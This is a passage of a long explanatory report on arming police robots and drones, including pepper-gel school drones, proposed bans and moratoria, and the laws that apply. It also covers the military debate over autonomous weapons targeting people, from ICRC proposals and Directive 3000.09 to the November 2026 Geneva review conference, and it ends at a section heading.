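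The company has tested the drones in drills and demonstrations, but nobody has yet used them in a real shooting. It had given 25 demonstrations by early 2026, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas company pitches drone response to school shootings*. In January, police and other emergency workers joined a drill at a high school in Boerne, Texas, while the pupils were on holiday. Pilots searched the rooms, flew medical supplies to actors playing the injured, and filmed a pretend gunman surrendering. At the company's headquarters, a drone flew into a boxing dummy. These tests are fair evidence that the pilots can fly quickly indoors and hit what they aim at, but much weaker evidence of how a person who has come to kill would react.

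Some of the benefit may not depend on weapons. Trevor Autrey, the deputy stationed at Deltona, told WTXL that the drones would help him find an attacker faster and would distract the attacker if he had to confront one. Magill (2025) contacted two Texas districts that were considering the system, including Boerne's, and neither seemed interested in arming the drones with pepper spray or flash grenades. A school could buy the cameras without the pepper gel, which would make a pilot's mistake much less dangerous.

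Florida plans to count violent incidents at its three pilot schools, measure response times, and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer. These measures are unlikely to show whether the drones stop gunmen. Education Week counted 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths nationwide between January and late May 2026, so the pilot schools will probably have none. Marston told Von Quednow that he had applied for grants to evaluate the drones and wanted a study in a peer-reviewed journal. Kenneth Trump, another school security consultant, thinks schools should demand independent research before adopting the drones. That seems right, at least for the drones' weapons, since pupils would bear most of the risk if those went wrong.

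### A simulated school shooting

King told WTXL that his company is winning if it can get a gunman to do anything other than shoot people. Laura Carno, who trains teachers to use guns in an emergency, told The Washington Times that a killer can keep shooting through distractions. A virtual-reality experiment at Pennsylvania State University offers some evidence on who is right.

McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, asked 150 men to play a school shooter in a virtual copy of Columbine High School, the site of a 1999 massacre. The men were university students and staff, with an average age of 23.5. Each had five minutes to shoot as many simulated pupils and teachers as he could. About 30 of them faced no robot. The rest faced two wheeled robots, one on each floor, which could move 30% faster than the men could walk.

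McClurg varied how the robots approached and what they used to distract the shooter. An aggressive robot raced to where its software predicted he would be in five seconds, while a passive one followed him from five metres away. Each group had about 30 men.

| Robots' approach | Distraction | Average victims | Change from no robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robots | None | 35.2 | |
| Aggressive | Robot's presence only | 32.1 | −9% |
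| Aggressive | Lights and siren | 29.2 | −17% |
| Passive | Lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 | −30% |
| Aggressive | Lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 | −47% |

The study's headline result is that the last group had 46.6% fewer victims. Even in that group, the average participant shot about 19 people. Across all the robot groups combined, there were 25.5% fewer victims. After McClurg adjusted for the number of comparisons, that 25.5% result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

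Most of the reduction in victims came from smoke. When McClurg added it to an aggressive robot's lights and siren, the number of victims fell by more than a third. The fall with lights and a siren alone was small enough to be due to chance in groups of this size. Participants looked at the aggressive robots nearly three times as much as at the passive ones, but the aggressive approach did not clearly save more people. Blocking the shooter's view seems to have worked better than drawing his attention, which gives Carno some support.

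The comparison group is a weakness because McClurg describes the men who faced no robot as coming from an earlier study in one place and as part of this study in another. If they came from the earlier study, the men were not randomly assigned to face a robot or not, and other differences between the two studies could explain some of the 46.6%. The finding about smoke is more reliable because every man in that comparison faced robots.

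Students wearing headsets may also behave differently from real gunmen, although McClurg cites earlier work in which such participants fired about as many shots as real gunmen, about as accurately, and hit about as many people. Unlike real robots, the simulated ones always knew where the shooter was, and their sensors and motors never failed. McClurg also didn't measure whether the smoke would slow down people trying to escape.

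The experiment is only indirect evidence about Campus Guardian Angel. Its robots steered themselves towards the shooter and carried no weapon, so McClurg tested distraction, not pepper gel, ramming or the skill of a pilot in Austin. Mithril's drones do have lights and sirens, but these had little clear effect in the experiment, and published descriptions of the drones don't mention smoke. Pepper gel might also stop a gunman from seeing his victims, but the pilot would first have to hit him in the face with it.

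## The case for keeping weapons off police robots

Plans by schools in Florida and Georgia to use pepper-gel drones helped prompt a new call for a ban. Writing for the digital-rights group EFF in June, Guariglia (2026) argued in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* that cities should not buy armed robots or drones. San Francisco bars its police from killing with a robot, but EFF thinks that is not enough. It wants laws that cover drones as well as ground robots and ban every kind of bodily harm, including harm from pepper spray, rubber bullets, Tasers and being hit by the machine.

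Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* urged governments to copy a bill that two New York City council members proposed in 2021. The group objects most strongly to machines that select and attack people without meaningful human control, and it wants them banned in policing, border control and war. Meaningful human control requires a person to understand, decide on and answer for each use of force. The group's strongest objection doesn't apply to a robot like the one in Dallas, whose operator made every important decision, so the case against remotely operated weapons needs other arguments.

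### A ban or a moratorium

The Policing Project, based at New York University's law school, asks for a moratorium. Its model policy would bar police from putting a weapon on a robot for use against a person, using any robot in a way reasonably likely to injure someone, or using one to physically threaten anyone. Max Isaacs, who directs the project's technology work, does not rule out armed robots permanently, but he told Governing that "at least now, the evidence isn't there" (*The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots*).

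For now, a ban and a moratorium would stop nearly the same things. Either would have kept police in Lubbock from using a robot to fire tear gas at a man and then driving it on top of him. They differ in what they could allow later. In 2021 EFF called for a "flat-out ban" and applied it even to Dallas, because it thought that allowing armed robots in an emergency would make them normal. The Policing Project leaves open whether police might one day use a robot as Dallas police did.

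The moratorium could last until a task force had studied the subject. The task force would look at the products on sale and in development, set standards for safety and accuracy, and work out what safeguards police would need. It would also find out what the public thinks of armed robots, especially in the communities where police are most likely to use them. If the moratorium has no end date and nobody appoints the task force, it is a ban in practice, but if it ends on a fixed date, police could start arming robots before the research is finished.

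### From emergencies to routine use

EFF's main argument is that police acquire equipment for extreme cases and then use it in ordinary ones. Its best example is the cell-site simulator, which police use to track mobile phones. It was developed for foreign battlefields and brought home to fight terrorism, but police have since used one to catch a man who stole $57 worth of food. EFF also argues that taking a technology away from police is far harder than stopping them from buying it.

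San Francisco's police answered that using a robot to kill would be "a rare and exceptional circumstance", according to AlterNet's *San Francisco Police Department wants to use robots to kill criminal suspects* (2022). There has been no second such killing in the ten years since Dallas, which supports their claim. EFF's examples are also mostly surveillance tools, which police can use on many people without their knowing. Someone injured by a robot can complain or sue, which may make police more careful.

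The Taser is a closer comparison. Supporters present it as an alternative to the gun, but officers have also used it on people in handcuffs. A weapon that seems unlikely to kill is easier to justify using, so EFF's argument is probably stronger against a robot with pepper spray than against one with a bomb.

Wood's *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill* describes another, lesser-known case, from Dixmont, Maine. Police went to the home of a man in a mental health crisis, who began shooting from his window at their armoured vehicle. They sent a robot with an explosive to the house, which collapsed. The man survived, so Dixmont doesn't appear in counts of people killed by police robots. He was dangerous, but police had much less reason to use explosives on him than on Micah Johnson, who had already killed five people.

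Drones are becoming a normal part of police work. Lipton (2026), in *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*, reports that hundreds of American departments have met a requirement for sending drones to emergency calls. This is not evidence that the departments want to arm their drones, but a department that already has drones and pilots in daily use would find it easier to add a weapon than a department without them.

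A department could weaken EFF's argument by arming a few robots, reporting every use publicly and showing over several years that it used them only in real emergencies. But no department can build that record without first taking the risk EFF warns about.

EFF is particularly worried about protests, where it thinks armed robots would scare people into staying home. New York City has paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to settle a lawsuit over police using a powerful loudspeaker to punish protesters. More accurate weapons wouldn't reduce the fear of attending, and a drone that could reliably pick out one marcher might increase it. Lawmakers could ban armed robots at protests and allow them elsewhere, but this would reassure protesters only if they trusted police to obey the ban.

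### Bystanders and hackers

EFF calls "antagonizing an active shooter with a small drone" a dangerous idea. In a crowded corridor, the drone might hit a bystander or someone trying to help. The gunman might also shoot at it and hit people running away behind it. EFF notes that the online demonstrations it has seen show drones crashing into stationary mannequins.

The worry that a school gunman will shoot at the drone and hit people behind it is weaker than it seems, because he is probably already shooting at people. The drone could draw his fire away from them as easily as towards them. A pupil hit by pepper gel by mistake is much better off than one hit by a bullet, but this supports using the drone only if police would otherwise have fired a gun. If they would have waited and kept talking, the drone adds a danger.

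Robots also break down or make things worse by accident. In 2011 a San Francisco police robot dropped some old grenades and ran over them, though none went off, according to Governing.

Tests could settle much of this. Researchers could compare how often pilots and police officers hit the wrong person in the same drill, firing harmless projectiles in a corridor full of moving volunteers. If the pilots did clearly better and the weapons rarely misfired, little of the argument about bystanders would remain.

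EFF also predicts that hackers will "inevitably" try to take over armed police robots, and notes that they have already taken over police surveillance cameras. A hacker who controlled an armed robot could shoot people, not just spy on them. Controlling the robot by cable, as Remotec recommends, is a good defense for a slow ground robot but not for a drone flown by radio. Independent security tests could reduce the danger for a particular machine, but police would have to repeat them as hackers found new methods.

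### Weak oversight and missing research

The Policing Project gives two reasons for its moratorium. One is that American police lack effective oversight and the law often shields them from liability when they do wrong. The other is that too little research exists on how armed robots would affect people and their rights.

The point about oversight has a good deal of support. Guariglia told Governing that most American departments have no policies or standards on acceptable uses of robots and drones. San Francisco has argued about police robots as publicly as any American city, yet Lipton and Hussain (2026) say in *EFF to San Francisco Police* that its police expanded their use of drones faster than their written policy allowed and evaded local and state oversight. EFF is campaigning on the subject, so this is one side's account. But if this account is right, even a city with rules and an attentive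 public can struggle to control how its police use these machines.

Police can reply that departments can restrain themselves. New York's police department already bans its officers from arming robots and says it uses robots to preserve human life, as CBS News reported in *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. Eleni Manis, of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, answers that a law would make the ban permanent. That matters because a police chief can change a department's policy.

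The argument about oversight would still apply if the robots improved, because it is about the police. Even with a drone that never missed, an officer could choose the wrong target, and the person hurt might still be unable to sue. Changing the law could address the problem, and the Policing Project suggests that the task force consider removing immunity when reckless or negligent use of an armed robot injures someone.

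The argument that oversight is too weak for police to use robots with pepper spray applies just as well to the guns and Tasers that officers already carry. The best reply to this objection is probably that lawmakers can still ban armed robots before police come to depend on them, while few would consider disarming officers.

EFF also asks whether the programmer or the police department would be responsible if an autonomous robot wrongly shot someone. The company that made the software might refuse to explain it, claiming trade secrecy. These problems are smaller with remote operation, because investigators can at least find out who gave the command.

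The lack of research is the easiest objection to remove, if studies produce good results. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, thinks police already have good reason to use armed robots. He vetoed a ban on them in 2024, saying that police sometimes use the robots to drive armed people out of barricaded buildings with less-lethal force (Police Magazine, 2024). Critics of a new bill in New York City argue that police should be free to use effective technology as threats change, according to Fox 5 NY's *City Council bill would ban weaponized NYPD robot dogs*.

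Newsom showed that police find these robots useful, but not that the robots reduce injuries. Departments that have fired gas from robots could publish how often the person came out, who was hurt and what officers would have done without the robot. They could do this during a moratorium, since they would only need records of past cases. Researchers could also run more simulations like the one with virtual school gunmen.

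### The law on arming police robots

Guariglia wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (November 30, 2026) that many Americans are realising no laws protect them from armed police robots and drones. This claim about the law is mostly right for ground robots but too broad for drones.

Since 2018, federal law has prohibited anyone from flying a drone with a "dangerous weapon" attached unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $25,000. The FAA's *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* defines a dangerous weapon as any item used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious bodily injury. A gun clearly qualifies, but pepper spray might not, because it is meant to hurt people without seriously injuring them. The rule therefore protects people better from lethal drones than from less-lethal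 ones, and it doesn't cover ground robots.

North Dakota's 2015 law on police drones has a similar gap. It bans lethal weapons but allows "less lethal" ones, such as Tasers and tear gas. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, the original bill banned all weapons on drones, but a lobbyist friendly to police and the drone industry got the wording changed at the last minute.

California does not ban armed police robots. AB 481, the state law that required San Francisco's police to seek approval for their robots, governs only who decides whether robots can be armed, so a city council could still vote to allow weapons.

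Legislators have proposed stricter rules elsewhere, so far with little success:

| Bill | What it would mean for police | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Int. 2240-A (2021) | No robots with weapons designed to kill or seriously injure, and no other use likely to do so | Did not become law |
| Massachusetts (2023) | No armed robots or drones, except to dispose of explosives | Did not pass |
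| California, AB 2681 (2024) | No armed robots or drones | Governor vetoed it |
| New York State, S3133 (2025) | Exempts at least some police from a general ban on armed robots and drones | In committee |
| New York State, S3049 and A7180 (2025) | No armed robots, robots that may injure people, or surveillance robots | In committee |
| New York City, Int. 871 (2026) | No armed ground robots, and no other use likely to injure | In committee |

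Wood quotes the 2021 New York City bill that Human Rights Watch recommended as a model. The bill defines a weapon as "a device designed to inflict death or serious physical injury", so it would probably have allowed a robot with pepper spray. It is therefore much weaker than the ban EFF wants.

Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced a stricter version on April 30, 2026. *NYC bill would ban NYPD use of armed robots in policing* (Thompson and Yancey-Bragg, 2026) reports that she called it the Asimov Act, presumably after the science-fiction writer whose robots may not harm people. *NYC Council Introduction 871* (intro.nyc, 2026) lists the bill with the Committee on Public Safety and says it covers any use "substantially likely to cause physical injury". The injury no longer has to be serious. But Gutiérrez told CBS News that the bill would not apply to drones, which Axon and Campus Guardian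 Angel chose to carry their less-lethal weapons.

The Massachusetts bill had an unusual mix of supporters, including the ACLU of Massachusetts, the robot maker Boston Dynamics and a drone industry association. It would have fined people $5,000 to $25,000 for making, selling or using armed robots, or for using any robot to threaten or restrain someone. The police exception covered only explosives disposal. Officers could have kept their bomb robots, but they would have had no clear permission to kill someone with one, as Dallas police did.

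New York's S3133 has a much wider exception. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* reports that its sponsors were partly reacting to videos of robots and drones with flamethrowers. Civilians could face penalties of $25,000 to $100,000. Exempt police would have to disclose when they used an armed robot and get a warrant wherever they would normally need one. The bill might stop hobbyists, but it does little about the dangers EFF describes.

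S3049 and its companion in the state assembly, A7180, deal directly with police. An earlier version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the executive law*, counted any device designed to injure people, even nonlethally, as a weapon. Neither S3049 nor S3133, the other Senate bill, seems close to passing. BillTrack50's *NY S03133* (2025) and Legilist's *S 3049* (2025) both date the latest action to January 7, 2026. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bills if legislators don't act before the 2025–26 session ends.

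Popular Science also describes a Montana bill that would ban anyone, including police, from arming robots, and a Rhode Island bill that would ban police from acquiring robot dogs and drones, even unarmed ones. Neither had passed when the article was published.

### Makers' promises

With so few laws, a lot depends on what manufacturers will sell and what they let customers do. In 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots and asked lawmakers to prevent others from doing so. Boston Dynamics has a commercial reason for taking this position. Robert Playter, its chief executive at the time, said robots would succeed in the long run only if people didn't worry that they would cause harm.

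The company also has a way to enforce its promise. Buyers of Spot, its four-legged robot, must agree not to use it as a weapon or to harm or intimidate anyone. If they break the agreement, their software licence ends and Boston Dynamics may disable some or all of the robot's functions. That could be quicker than taking a police department to court. But Wood points out that the company can change these terms from one contract to the next, and that the terms don't define "intimidate".

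Police can also buy from other manufacturers. Ghost Robotics, another maker of robot dogs, has built one that carries a rifle and marketed it to the military, according to the ACLU. Remotec sells a mount for firing gas canisters from its bomb-disposal robots.

Skydio, one of the largest suppliers of drones to American police, shows that a maker's position on weapons can change. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed it among the companies with measures against arming their products. In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, was asked on a podcast about the belief that Skydio would stop the military from putting weapons on its drones. He said the company had "gotten some things wrong", and that it was misguided for people in a Silicon Valley office to ban uses that seemed bad to them.

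EFF took this to mean that Skydio will not restrict what any of its customers do. Bry did not go that far. He was asked about the military, and he did not say he wanted police to arm drones. But his reasoning would apply to police too, and Skydio supplies some departments with whole fleets. His reasoning is also a fairly good argument for legislation, because if manufacturers shouldn't decide whether police may arm drones, elected lawmakers are the obvious people to decide.

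## Whether a machine may choose a human target: the two sides in the military debate

In Dallas and Lubbock, an operator chose the person the robot used force on, and the companies behind the Taser and pepper-gel drones promised that a human would pilot them. Militaries already have some weapons that pick their own targets. Warships, for example, carry guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, because a sailor might react too slowly. Few people object to these guns, and the main treaty proposals would let navies keep them.

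One side of the military debate wants a treaty that forbids autonomous weapon systems from targeting people. The other thinks the existing laws of war are enough, and would let armies use such weapons against people wherever they can do so lawfully.

### A treaty to keep people from being targets

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, has called for new rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* proposes banning those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that apply force directly to people. States would strictly regulate the rest, as the aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons" (ICRC, 2026).

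The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) suggests wording for the second ban. States could not develop or use a lethal autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". They also could not use one with a target profile that represents a person. A target profile is the pattern that the weapon's sensors look for, such as a shape, a heat signature or a speed.

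This wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning them. The ICRC regards a mine as a crude autonomous weapon because whoever steps on it sets it off, and nobody chooses that person. A robot gun that fires at anything warm and upright has much better sensors, but its user doesn't choose the victim either.

The ICRC would also limit the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. These targets stay military, whereas a civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers but may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time the weapon strikes.

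Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of 270 civil society organisations, wants a broader treaty. Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the campaign, lists three main obligations for the treaty in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025). States would have to keep meaningful human control over all use of force. They would also have to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that by their nature work without such control, and regulate all other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting where and for how long they can operate.

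Both proposals would ban a robot that picks people to shoot. They differ most on policing. The campaign's treaty would apply to police as well as armies, while the ICRC has concentrated on armed conflict.

### Judging every attack in advance

The legal case for a ban starts with the duties that the laws of war place on people. A commander has to decide whether a target is a fighter or a civilian, whether an attack would do excessive harm to civilians, and what precautions to take. Someone who fires at a person with a rifle or from a remotely operated drone can make these judgements about that person at that moment.

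According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, and probably won't know, which person will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that, when switching the weapon on, the user has to judge whether every possible strike would be lawful.

Suppose a commander leaves a robot gun at a crossroads from dawn until dusk, set to shoot anyone carrying a rifle. At dawn, the only armed people nearby are enemy fighters. By noon, some of those fighters are lying wounded beside their rifles, and a farmer has picked one up to guard his house. The commander would have had to foresee these changes at dawn, or know that the gun would detect them.

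The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack the thief during the theft if the thief intends to help the enemy, but not if the thief only wants to sell the weapons. A camera would show the same thing in both cases. The ICRC argues that nobody can turn judgements like this into a formula for a target profile. A fighter who surrenders or collapses from a wound also becomes protected from attack within seconds. An army that made large-scale use of weapons unable to recognise this might in effect be fighting to leave no survivors.

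This argument is strong against a weapon that stays on for hours where civilians live, but weaker against one that is on for half a minute. The law allows artillery even though the crew can't be sure who will be standing where a shell lands. If a commander has just seen that a trench holds only enemy soldiers who are still firing, a drone that picks one of them seconds later adds fairly little uncertainty.

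The ICRC's own conclusion doesn't rule out such cases. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which targeting people this way wouldn't carry a significant risk of breaking the law. That is a good reason for a ban if the safe cases are rare and armies would stretch any exception made for them, but it doesn't show that every use would be unlawful today.

### Weapons that nobody can predict

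Unpredictability is a separate problem. An autonomous weapon can go wrong because its target profile describes the wrong things, its sensors misread the scene, its software finds a match where there is none, or its shot misses. Engineers can measure many of these errors in tests. But an enemy will also try to fool the sensors or hack the software, and the weapon may encounter other machines that nobody tested it against.

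The ICRC worries most about weapons whose software works in ways users can't explain, and compares using them to "blind firing". It is also concerned about swarms, which can behave collectively in ways nobody designed, and about systems that keep learning after an attack begins. It thinks these learning systems would probably already be unlawful, because commanders can't direct a weapon at a military target if they can't foresee what it will do.

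Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer that nobody can fully explain a soldier's decisions either, and that an army can measure how often a machine errs without understanding how it works. This reply is fair but incomplete, because a software fault may be present in thousands of copies, whereas a soldier's bad judgement affects only that soldier's shots. An army would also need to test the machine against people seriously trying to deceive it.

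The argument applies equally to a weapon that targets tanks, since it may mistake a school bus for a tank. It therefore supports the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons better than its proposed ban on targeting people. If engineers could make an anti-personnel weapon predictable enough, opponents would have to rely on their other arguments.

### Dignity

One of those arguments would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine can't understand or respect the value of a human life because it isn't alive, and that it treats the people it kills as data points. Campaigners call this "digital dehumanization". An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". The UN secretary-general has called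 autonomous weapons "morally repugnant".

The obvious objection is that war already kills people without anyone considering them as individuals. A bomber crew may never see the soldiers below, and a soldier who does see his enemy may kill him with contempt. It isn't clear that these victims die with more dignity than someone shot by a robot.

Supporters of a ban can reply that the bomber crew at least decided to attack that place at that time. But someone also decides to switch on an autonomous weapon. The difference is one of degree, in how closely anyone had to think about the people who would die. A weapon that searches for targets across a city for a week is much worse in this respect than one that is on for 30 seconds over a single trench.

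The dignity argument will not persuade everyone. Someone who cares mainly about how many innocent people die would accept the machine if it killed fewer of them. The argument is probably stronger in policing, where the target is a member of the public and police have to justify force against that particular person.

### The same machine in police hands

Human Rights Watch expects police to use autonomous weapons too. In its 2025 report, it argues that these weapons would threaten human rights obligations and principles: life, peaceful assembly, dignity, non-discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. To meet the stricter rules for police, a machine would have to tell from a person's voice, face and movements whether the threat was real, and then try to calm the person down.

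The machine's presence might also change how the person behaves. Someone facing an armed robot may not know what they are supposed to do, and may freeze, run or wave their arms. Software could misclassify these signs of fear as a threat. Police officers also misread frightened people, but a person can usually guess what an officer wants, and can ask.

At a demonstration, software would have to distinguish violent protesters from peaceful ones. Human Rights Watch thinks it would do this badly, and shares EFF's worry that armed robots would scare people away from protests. It also warns that biased training data could make a system more dangerous to people of colour or people with disabilities. If a robot wrongfully killed someone, prosecutors might struggle to convict an operator who could not have foreseen what it would do.

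The privacy argument is weaker. Human Rights Watch says that developing these weapons would probably require mass surveillance to gather data on people. Some developers might well use mass surveillance, but others could train a system on staged or simulated scenes.

According to the report, software seems unlikely ever to interpret people as well as other people do. That prediction could prove wrong, since AI systems have quickly become better at describing events in a video. But recognising a knife is easier than knowing whether the man holding it intends to use it, a judgement that even the Sacramento deputies got wrong.

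### Relying on the law that exists

Opponents of a ban point out that the laws of war already apply to new weapons, and the ICRC agrees that they do. An army may not use a weapon that it can't aim at a military target, or attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. A robot that can't meet these rules is already unlawful. A ban would therefore mainly prevent lawful uses, and more soldiers might die as a result. States that obeyed the ban might also have to fight states that didn't.

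The border between North and South Korea is a good test of this argument. It has fences, warning signs and hardly any civilians, and Samsung designed its sentry gun for use there. An autonomous gun there would be much less likely to kill a bystander than one in a city. But North Korean soldiers occasionally cross the border to defect, so even there the gun would need to recognise someone who was surrendering.

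Opponents of a ban also have to explain why armies would apply the existing rules properly. The rules on proportionality and precaution are general, so two commanders could honestly disagree about whether a certain robot may be used on a certain street. A ban on letting machines target people would be much easier to apply.

### Directive 3000.09

The best-known national policy is the U.S. Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the original 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, though many people think the directive does require one. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), doesn't ban autonomous weapons either.

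The central rule of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This could mean approving each shot, or it could mean deciding where and when to switch on a machine that then picks its own targets. Human Rights Watch complained that the directive doesn't say what level is appropriate or who decides. The wording is deliberately vague because the right amount of supervision for a missile interceptor would be wrong for a robot in a village. But this vagueness also leaves open whether software may choose a person to kill.

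The directive is more specific about testing. A weapon has to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It has to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or ask the operator what to do.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. A substantial change to the software, the mission or the intended targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

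Some weapons are exempt from this review. One exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Others cover supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, vehicles and ships against incoming fire, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The exemptions for autonomous weapons apply only to attacks on objects, so a robot that picked people to shoot would have to go through senior review, though the officials could approve it.

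| Weapon | Under the ICRC's proposal | Under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone whose operator selects each target | Not covered | No senior review |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles while the crew supervises | Allowed, with limits | No senior review |
| Drone that searches for tanks and attacks them by itself | Allowed if predictable, with limits | Senior review |
| Robot gun that selects people to shoot | Banned | Senior review, then allowed if approved |

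Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. How much the review protects people depends largely on the officials who carry it out, and a president can replace most of them.

The policy may soon change. On June 5, 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the memorandum also told the military to adopt AI faster and reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration.

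A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, with concerns that a rushed update might shorten testing or make it harder for commanders to use their judgement. He also warned of friendly fire and harm to civilians. The update was still pending in July, and the department does not appear to have published one since the deadline passed in early September, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force.

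### Arkin's argument that robots could behave better

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known moral case for autonomous weapons. He starts with how badly people behave in war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he cited a US Army survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq. Fewer than half agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and about a tenth said they had mistreated non-combatants or damaged their property unnecessarily.

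Arkin argued that a robot could avoid some of the causes of this behaviour. It doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait to see whether someone is a threat. It doesn't panic, and it doesn't want revenge for a dead friend. It may also be less likely to ignore evidence that contradicts what it expects. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. They believed a fighter jet was diving towards them, although the ship's system showed the aircraft climbing.

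He also designed software called an "ethical governor", which would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them. He thought robots would be imperfect but could eventually do better than human soldiers in certain narrow missions. If he is right, more innocent people would die under a permanent ban.

One reply is that many terrible mistakes don't come from fear or anger. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

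Ramos concludes that a machine should inform such decisions but not make them, because it matches patterns without understanding the situation. A child crouching by a road, for example, might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos's story only partly supports this conclusion. It shows that a machine unaffected by stress might have made the same mistake if given the same misleading information, but not that it would have done worse. He thinks software that could spot contradictions in the reports might have helped. The Vincennes crew missed such a contradiction on their screens, so software that warned them clearly might have saved the airliner without controlling any weapons.

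Remote operation also offers much of what Arkin wants, since an operator in a safe room has less reason to panic. Soldiers' fear for their own lives therefore supports moving them out of danger more than it supports removing people from the decision. Arkin's argument is stronger when applied to anger and prejudice, which an operator can feel at any distance.

Emotions can also prevent killing. Human Rights Watch notes that a police officer can relate to a suspect as a fellow human being, which helps the officer read the suspect's intentions. Soldiers have sometimes refused orders to fire on civilians, whereas a robot would do what its software allowed, and a government planning a massacre could leave out the ethical governor. Human Rights Watch accepts that soldiers and police also break the rules, "sometimes egregiously", but answers that people can understand and accept the consequences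 of what they did, as Ramos did when he immediately told his commander that the decision to fire was his.

Researchers could test Arkin's claim by putting soldiers, remote operators and an autonomous system through the same staged scenes, with civilians, wounded fighters and people trying to deceive them, and comparing the mistakes. Nobody has yet shown a machine doing better than people in conditions like these. Arkin has supported a moratorium until robots can meet that standard, so for now his position would keep most of these weapons off the battlefield, much as a ban would. Good test results would end his moratorium, but someone who objects on grounds of dignity would still want the ban.

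### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have argued about whether a machine may choose a human target mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

By the summer of 2026, a group of government experts had drafted possible rules. The draft would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons if their users couldn't anticipate and limit the effects as the laws of war require. It called for human judgement and control, and for testing in realistic conditions. But it didn't ban targeting people, and it no longer limited targets to those that are military by nature. The ICRC thought these gaps seriously weakened the text, but still urged governments to use it as the basis for a treaty.

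They had a chance to do so at the convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended on November 21. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a legally binding protocol. According to JURIST, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding agreement or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary rules. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. In an earlier paper, it had said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

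The conference could not agree to start treaty negotiations. Instead, it gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to write an international instrument, and put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, and Stop Killer Robots called the decision diluted.

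Both reactions are understandable. The experts now have the job of writing an instrument, which is more than they had before. But the United States and Russia gave up very little, since either can still insist in 2028 that the text be voluntary. A binding treaty based on the summer draft would also have left out the rule campaigners care about most, unless they had got it added.

Supporters of a treaty can begin talks without consensus. Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out before the conference that a majority of the convention's members, 65 or more, can call a negotiating conference open to all states. The 98 states would be more than enough if they are all members and those merely open to the idea would vote for it.

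They could also negotiate a ban outside the convention, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. An autonomous weapons ban negotiated this way would probably not bind the countries best able to build the weapons, although it might make them harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.

### Why police robots would mostly escape

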